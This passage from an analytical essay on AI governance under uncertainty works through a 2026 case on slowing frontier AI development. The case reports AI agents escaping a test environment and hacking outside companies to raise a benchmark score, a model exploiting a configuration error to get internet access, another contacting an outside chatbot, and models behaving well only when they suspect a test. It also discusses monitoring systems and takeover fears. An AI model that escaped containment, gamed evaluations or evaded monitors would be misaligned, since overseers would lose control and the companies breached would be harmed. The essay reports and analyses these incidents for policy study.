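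Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard to the regret-based standard that Robust Decision Making normally uses. They add that a fixed standard fits catastrophes better, because a disaster that nobody could have prevented involves no regret, however bad it is.

The harder problem is that "acceptable in more futures" depends on which futures are on the list. If the standard is 50 and the list has one easy world and one hard one, moving fast passes in half of the futures. If an analyst splits the hard world into nine versions, moving fast passes in only a tenth. Counting futures this way is equivalent to giving each one an equal probability, though the method was meant for people who have no probabilities to give.

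Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply for cases where the list consists of probability functions, as in an imprecise credence. None of those functions has to be the correct one, so measuring how many favour an option doesn't assign a probability to anything. They admit that this doesn't work for a list of futures, because exactly one future will happen. They reach no firm conclusion about robust satisficing and note that nobody can yet know how well it works for long-term decisions.

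Real lists of scenarios can be badly skewed. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios used to develop an American list of emergency abilities involved terrorism. To avoid this, they choose in advance a few ways in which scenarios can differ, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. Readers can then see which differences the researchers considered, but the method doesn't reveal differences that everyone overlooked.

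Leaving out one future can also make an option look much safer than it is. The first example assumes that a prepared government will always intervene in time. Suppose we add a future in which alignment is hard and the government acts too late. Preparing then scores −100, the same as moving fast. Its largest regret rises from 20 to 120, and restricting becomes the minimax regret choice.

### Paying to find out first

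Sometimes a decision-maker can reduce the uncertainty before choosing. Muehlhauser imagines a risky grant with a 40% chance of gaining 100 units and a 20% chance of losing 100, which gives it an expected value of 20. If a funder could learn in advance whether the grant would do harm, she would refuse it if so and fund it otherwise, raising the expected value to 0.4 × 100 = 40. The information is therefore worth 20 units.

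She has to subtract the cost of the study and any benefit lost by waiting for it. Say the study costs 4 units, and waiting shrinks the grant's effects by a quarter. She can then expect 0.75 × 40 − 4 = 26 units, which is still better than funding the grant immediately. If waiting would shrink the effects by more than 40%, she should decide now.

Studies are also sometimes wrong. If this one detects 80% of harmful grants but wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, funding only the grants that pass is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 28 units. The same delay and cost reduce that to 17, so she would do better to fund the grant without the study.

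The same reasoning applies to the government. If it would otherwise prepare, finding out whether alignment is easy is worth 20 units, because preparing falls 20 units short of the best option in both worlds. An official who is 95% sure that alignment is easy would otherwise move fast. She sees a 5% chance that moving fast falls 120 units short, so finding out is worth only 6 units to her. Research is worth most to people whose minds it could change, and they may not control the research budget.

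### Radical optionality

Some information will arrive only as AI develops. The government could then keep its options open, if it will recognise the right moment to act and still be able to act at that point. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, propose such a strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well.

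They start from four assumptions: transformative AI may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight; and the institutions for that oversight take years to build. Their recommendations include reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and faster hiring of experts.

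Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its breakthrough. Winter and Bullock also opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, because it would have removed the states' options before Congress had chosen an alternative.

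The proposal is "radical" in how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that even if the money for a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition justifies the spending many times over. This argument holds if failed measures only waste money, but not if measures are as likely to do great harm as great good. Winter and Bullock limit it to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, so the main task is to show which measures those are.

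The strategy of preparing to intervene depends on the government acting in time. In the first example, suppose the chance that alignment is easy is 50%. Preparing is then worth 40 and restricting 30. If a late intervention would be as bad as moving fast, preparing is better than restricting only when the government has more than an 80% chance of acting in time. A government with good tests and experienced staff might manage that, but one that needs a new law during a crisis probably wouldn't, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

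Waiting can also close off options. A government can't recall a powerful model once its developer has published the weights, and companies that have grown rich on lightly regulated AI will have more money to spend on opposing new rules. Winter and Bullock argue that supporters of stricter rules should back lighter measures in the meantime, because sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of passing soon. This advice is reasonable unless the lighter measures make stricter ones less likely to pass later.

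Critics from the other side worry that a government with new regulatory powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that the powers to gather information and hire staff are not easily abused, and that elected officials should oversee the agencies. They are more concerned that a government could use its control of AI to entrench itself, so they left wider emergency powers off their list. Leaving those powers out makes abuse less likely, but it also gives the government fewer ways to stop a dangerous model quickly.

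### How much evidence should a rule require?

Many people who oppose early regulation say that governments should wait for better evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and the company never published a report on why. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a long run of safe results is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had industry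 ties that their article did not list, though it later carried a general note about unlisted affiliations.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. The paper accepts that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Its 15 goals for process regulation also include independent risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures.

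Different decisions need different standards of evidence, depending on what each could gain or lose. Suppose a rule loses *C* if the danger is unreal and gains *B* if it is real. The rule is worth having when the chance that the danger is real is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). A reporting rule that loses 1 unit or gains 20 needs only about a 5% chance. Choosing to restrict instead of preparing loses 40 units if alignment is easy and gains 20 if it is hard, so it needs a 67% chance that alignment is hard.

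The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since the 17 researchers demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies. They could still disagree about the downsides of a reporting rule. Some opponents fear that it will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the reported information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer if officials interpret the information well, but a frightening and unrepresentative incident could also lead them to adopt a bad rule.

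### Can "robust" measures do harm?

People often call reporting rules and testing robustly good, meaning that they help in almost any future. But Winter and Bullock acknowledge that onerous reporting could slow useful work, and that broad protection for whistleblowers could help employees take trade secrets. They think careful design can prevent most of these problems, though they also say that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, which makes design mistakes more harmful.

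Rules about documents can discourage people from writing things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later use the emails in court. For this reason, they want to make documentation compulsory. But if a rule covers only formal reports, engineers might discuss their most serious worries by phone, and regulators could end up learning less despite receiving more documents.

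Testing can do harm by making people less careful. Suppose that ten of 100 new models would each cause an accident if their developers released them to everyone at once. Without a test, the developers release every model gradually, which prevents six of the ten accidents. A regulator then introduces a test that catches half of the dangerous models, and developers release every model that passes to everyone at once. Five accidents now happen instead of four. If the developers had still released those models gradually, two would have happened.

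Testing and reporting rules can cause real harm, but most of their harms are smaller than those a race or a badly designed ban could cause, and officials can look for them. They can check whether developers become less careful after a model passes a test, or whether internal warnings become rarer after a reporting rule takes effect. Testing and reporting rules therefore need less evidence in their favour than restrictions do, but they still need some. A funder who calls them robust should be able to say which harms she looked for.

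### Dividing resources

A funder who can't tell which strategy is best may support several. The usual justification is diminishing returns, since the first million dollars spent on a problem tends to achieve more than the tenth. Suppose each doubling of spending on technical safety research adds 7 units of value, and each doubling on government expertise adds 3. If she has $10 million and is the only funder of either, she should give $7 million to safety research and $3 million to government expertise. If returns didn't diminish, she should give everything to whichever produced more per dollar.

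Most donors give alongside others, so the field can be diversified even if no single donor is. If others have already given $9 million to technical research and $1 million to government expertise, someone with another $1 million should give all of it to government expertise. To divide money well, donors need to know what others are funding and how quickly returns fall as an area gets more money.

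Dividing resources among strategies fails when they work against each other. A foundation that pays one group to speed up AI and another to slow it down may only raise salaries. It also fails when half a strategy produces less than half the result. If a government restricts most companies but lets one race ahead, it may accept most of the drawbacks of restriction and still face most of the danger. Dividing resources suits funders better than governments, which usually have to choose one law.

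### What to leave to later people

Strategists also have to divide their attention between questions that matter now and those that will matter later. People a few years from now will know more about advanced AI, and they may have AI systems that can do far more research than today's strategists can. This is a reason to leave some questions to those people, such as how to allocate resources in space.

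Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI systems will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, making today's work on it nearly worthless. Today's work then has about a tenth of the expected value it would have without that help. If returns diminish as in the funding example, the question should get about a tenth as much effort as an equally important one that must be answered before such help arrives. If the chance were 50%, it should get half as much effort as that other question. The prospect of later help therefore justifies doing less work on distant questions, but rarely justifies doing none.

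A 90% chance may be too optimistic for many questions. AI might become good at engineering well before it can reason about politics or ethics, outsiders might not have access to the best systems, and a good idea can take years to win support. Some preparation takes so long that it can't wait for better advice. A government can't hire and train a team of experts, or set up a network to detect new diseases, within a month of discovering that it needs one.

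Leaving a decision to people in the future makes more sense if they will still be able to make it, will know more than we do, and will want what we want. If a few companies or officials control the most advanced AI by then, they will be the ones deciding, and they may want something different from us even if they are better informed.

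## A worked case: slowing the development of frontier AI

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, was advancing faster than they could make it safe. They called for a slower pace. That can mean at least four things:

| Proposal | What stops | Who has to take part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Its own training or releases | That company | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 |
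| A coordinated wait | Use of each new model to build the next one, for a fixed period | All leading developers in a country | Amodei's proposal of 60 to 90 days |
| A national law | Any training or release that a regulator judges too dangerous | Developers under that government's control | The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress |
| An international halt | All development above some level of ability | Every country that could build such models | The moratorium that Martin and colleagues compared with other strategies |

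These can overlap. For example, Congress could pass a law that imposes the wait.

### The record of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of faster progress. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the incident had forced the company to pause training and that AI development might have to slow while society adapted.

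A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. People could sign without believing that AI should slow down yet. In its endorsement, OpenAI referred only to "some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduces the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

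On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. In September, one of the company's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

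On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

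David Sacks, who helps lead the president's council of science advisers, replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

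At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would also let regulators block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself and postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

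Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after the September essay.

### How much time a wait would buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

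The real delay would be shorter, because developers would keep working with their older models. If they worked 60% as fast without the new model, a 75-day wait would delay the next generation by only 30 days, and six waits would add up to a delay of about six months. Anthropic's own delay is limited in the same way. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

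A fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest. If each generation takes six months and all other work stops during a 75-day wait, the pace falls by 29%. If AI systems could build a new generation in 30 days, the same wait would cut the pace by 71%. This makes the proposal a reasonable safeguard against runaway self-improvement, even if it changes little today.

### What the extra time could achieve

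Extra time helps most directly if researchers use it to make models safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that today's models already show many of the problems researchers need to solve.

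OpenAI's pauses moderately support the view that time makes models safer. During the August pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a monitoring model then caught the September incident, in which a model in training had contacted an outside chatbot. The extra monitoring may well have helped. But the incident happened only weeks after the company tightened its security, so a two-week pause had not made containment reliable. The pauses would be much weaker evidence if the dangerous models of the future differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, because researchers would again be studying models unlike the dangerous ones.

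AI systems may soon do most safety research, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the time they have for it still matters. Amodei's wait exempts safety work, so for two or three months a company could use its best new model in safety research but not to make future models more capable. That might help more than the delay itself. However, each company would decide for itself which projects count as safety, an objection that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises against Anthropic's 14-day rule. The history of RLHF shows how easily safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. If companies relabelled much of their ordinary research as safety work, the wait would achieve almost nothing.

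Slowing down could also give governments time to prepare. In September, Congress had several AI bills before it, including the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". But the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the time Congress takes to pass a law, so only repeated waits or a long halt would help much. A wait could also do harm if officials treated it as a solution and put off stronger rules.

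Finally, slowing development gives evidence time to accumulate. The July incident caused little damage, but it changed what Altman was willing to say in public. Small accidents are more useful if people can respond to them before developers build something more capable. One incident is only modest evidence that governments and companies would learn from other incidents. And if models behaved well merely because they suspected a test, a period without incidents would make people overconfident instead of better informed.

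### How slowing down could do harm

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably used up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. OpenAI says that its September pause also hurt its competitive position, and that it can't tell whether rivals follow comparable standards. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

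This is good evidence that pausing alone hurts the company that does it. It is much weaker evidence that the pause makes the world less safe, because that depends on whether the company that takes the lead is less careful.

When a wait covers all American developers, the relevant rivals are Chinese. If they continued at full speed and each wait delayed American developers by 75 days, a nine-month lead would disappear after about four generations. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether Chinese companies would push the frontier forward themselves. If they mostly follow American models, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese companies, and little of the lead would be lost.

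Another concern is that developers can keep adding chips during a pause. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says the company can't cancel about 80% of this. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year. After a 75-day pause, a developer would have about a third more than before, enough for a modest advance. After two years it would have 16 times as much, which could produce the sudden advance that Martin and colleagues feared. This objection therefore applies mainly to long pauses. It would be much weaker if the pause also covered new data centres, or if investors stopped paying for chips that nobody could use for training.

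Delay also leads to deaths by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and advanced AI might bring many such cures. The slowdown would lead to fewer deaths than its length suggests, because it would restrict only the use of a new model to build better ones, and medical researchers could start using the model immediately. A halt would lead to far more deaths. Even so, slowing down could bring the benefits sooner if the alternative were an accident that led to a much longer ban.

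The evidence is thinnest on whether a wait would concentrate power. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies, which answers part of Sacks's objection. A successful start-up would still eventually face the same costs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan relies on officials with the power to shut AI down and does nothing to restrain them. But a company whose models build their own successors could pull far ahead of the rest, and a wait would limit this. A wait would concentrate power overall only if officials gained more control from it than the leading companies would have gained without it.

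### A model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom models when developing superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. His inputs include the chance of catastrophe, how fast safety research reduces it, how much better life would be after superintelligence, and how heavily people discount the future.

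He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many sets of assumptions, the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A much simpler version with invented figures shows where these results come from. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well and none if it went badly. Launching it immediately would then give them more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance of it going badly is below 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%.

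Choosing when to launch is a closer decision. Suppose the risk today is 20%, so launching now gives each person an average of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 years. About 0.8% of people would die during a one-year delay. If we ignore the ordinary year that everyone else lives while waiting, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points.

Before a superintelligent system exists, a year of research might cut the risk by only 0.3 points, so it is better to keep going. Once researchers have the system and can test it, they might learn much faster:

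| Pause before launch | Risk at launch | People still alive | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 800 |
| 1 year | 15% | 99.2% | 843 |
| 2 years | 13% | 98.4% | 856 |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 97.6% | 854 |

The best choice here is a two-year pause just before launch.

The result depends heavily on whose lives count. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, but left it for later. If future generations receive 99% of the weight in the simple model, a year's delay is justified if it cuts the risk by only about 0.006 points. Even the slow research before the system exists would then be enough to justify waiting. Bostrom also agrees with a reader that people who want their children to have happy lives have a reason to wait longer, but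 adds that wanting the same for their parents is a reason to hurry.

Rivals can also affect whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose that during a one-year pause a careless company might launch first, halfway through the year, with a 30% risk. The pause is then better than launching immediately only if the chance of such a launch is below about 30%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore lead such actors to launch sooner instead of making everyone safer. This is a reason to prefer a rule that covers every developer over each company's own judgement.

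Amodei's waits would come earlier than Bostrom's pause, between generations of ordinary models. In the simple model, a wait that delays progress by 30 days is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. That is a low threshold, and Amodei would say that researchers can learn enough from today's models to meet it. Someone who expects a careless rival to gain from each wait could still oppose waiting.

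### Two calibrated verdicts

Here is how an analyst might judge a law that makes every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days, compared with the voluntary arrangements of December 2026. All figures are illustrative.

> I think the law has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of existential catastrophe, a 20% chance of raising it and a 30% chance of making no real difference. I expect it to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points if it helps and raise it by 0.8 if it harms, so my best estimate is a cut of 0.14 points. Another month of work would probably move about ten percentage points between the chance of benefit and the chance of harm, in either direction, which would leave my estimate between zero and a cut of 0.28 points. My estimate depends mainly on whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether Chinese developers would catch up, and whether companies would use the time for safety.

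The same analyst might be less sure about one leading company that postpones its next large training run by three months while its rivals continue:

I think the pause has a 30% chance of lowering the risk, a 25% chance of raising it and a 45% chance of making no real difference. If it does change the risk, I expect a change of about 0.1 percentage points in either direction, so my best estimate is a cut of 0.005 points, or practically zero. Another month's work on the question could easily change that estimate to a small increase. It depends mainly on whether the company that takes the lead would be less careful, and whether rivals would adopt any safeguards that the pause produces.

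Supporters and opponents would fill in the same form differently:

| | Chance of benefit | Cut in risk if it helps | Chance of harm | Added risk if it does harm | Expected effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the law | 70% | 1.0 points | 10% | 0.5 points | Cut of 0.65 |
| Opponent of the law | 20% | 0.3 points | 45% | 1.0 points | Increase of 0.39 |
| Supporter of the lone pause | 45% | 0.2 points | 15% | 0.1 points | Cut of 0.075 |
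| Opponent of the lone pause | 10% | 0.05 points | 40% | 0.2 points | Increase of 0.075 |

The supporter of the law expects AI to start building its own successors soon and thinks Chinese developers mostly follow American ones. The opponent expects Chinese developers to overtake American ones and worries about what regulators would do with their new powers. If the opponent adopted the supporter's probabilities but kept his own estimates of how large the effects would be, he would expect the law to cut the risk by 0.11 points. If he adopted only the supporter's estimates of how large the effects would be, he would still expect the law to increase the risk slightly. The two should therefore look first for evidence about whether the law would help or harm, and only then for evidence about how much.

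People can support one proposal and oppose the other. Sacks urged the companies to slow down voluntarily but opposes the law. Someone who considers Anthropic unusually careful might oppose a voluntary slowdown but support the law, because a pause by Anthropic alone would help its rivals, while the law would slow them too.

Other critics think the law is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In the analyst's form, such critics would assign most of the probability to "no real difference". They might also fear that passing the law would make a ban less likely.

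An international halt would need to be assessed separately, with larger estimates of both benefit and harm. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has not said whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Without an answer, we can't tell how much of Amodei's opposition rests on doubts about China and how much on the benefits he thinks the world would lose.

### Observations that would move both sides

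The lead over rivals is the easiest crux to measure. Researchers can record how many months pass before a Chinese model matches the best American score on the same tests. If American developers adopt the wait and the gap shrinks by almost as many months as each wait lasts, supporters of the law should worry much more about rivals. If the gap hardly changes, opponents should worry less. The measure is imperfect because companies have stronger unreleased models, and the gap between those may be different.

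Verification is harder. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its postponed training run. But the company mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. Evaluators inside the company could provide better evidence by recording planned dates in advance and checking which models work on which projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz says neither has fully delivered it.

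Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that evaluators could verify compliance with the law. If they could, she would put the chance of benefit at 60% and of harm at 15%, and expect the law to cut risk by 0.24 points. If they couldn't, she would put the chance of benefit at 35% and of harm at 27.5%, and expect the law to raise risk by 0.01 points. These figures average out to her overall verdict, and they show that almost all the value she sees in the law depends on verification. Verification would be harder under an international halt. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei says that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance.

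Both sides can also look at what pauses produce. OpenAI has tightened its security and monitoring and built a control system that can stop a model within 35 seconds. During the September pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for documenting why a training run is safe enough to continue. This work is useful, but OpenAI had strong reasons to do much of it after July even if it had never paused.

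A more informative test would be whether a wait reveals serious flaws that ordinary testing had missed. Supporters of the law might give a 60% chance that evaluators will find such a flaw during at least one of the first three waits, and opponents a 20% chance. An observer who considered the two views equally likely should then become 75% confident in the supporters' view if evaluators find a flaw, and 33% confident in it if they find none. Before the first wait begins, the two sides could publish their forecasts and an agreed definition of a serious flaw.
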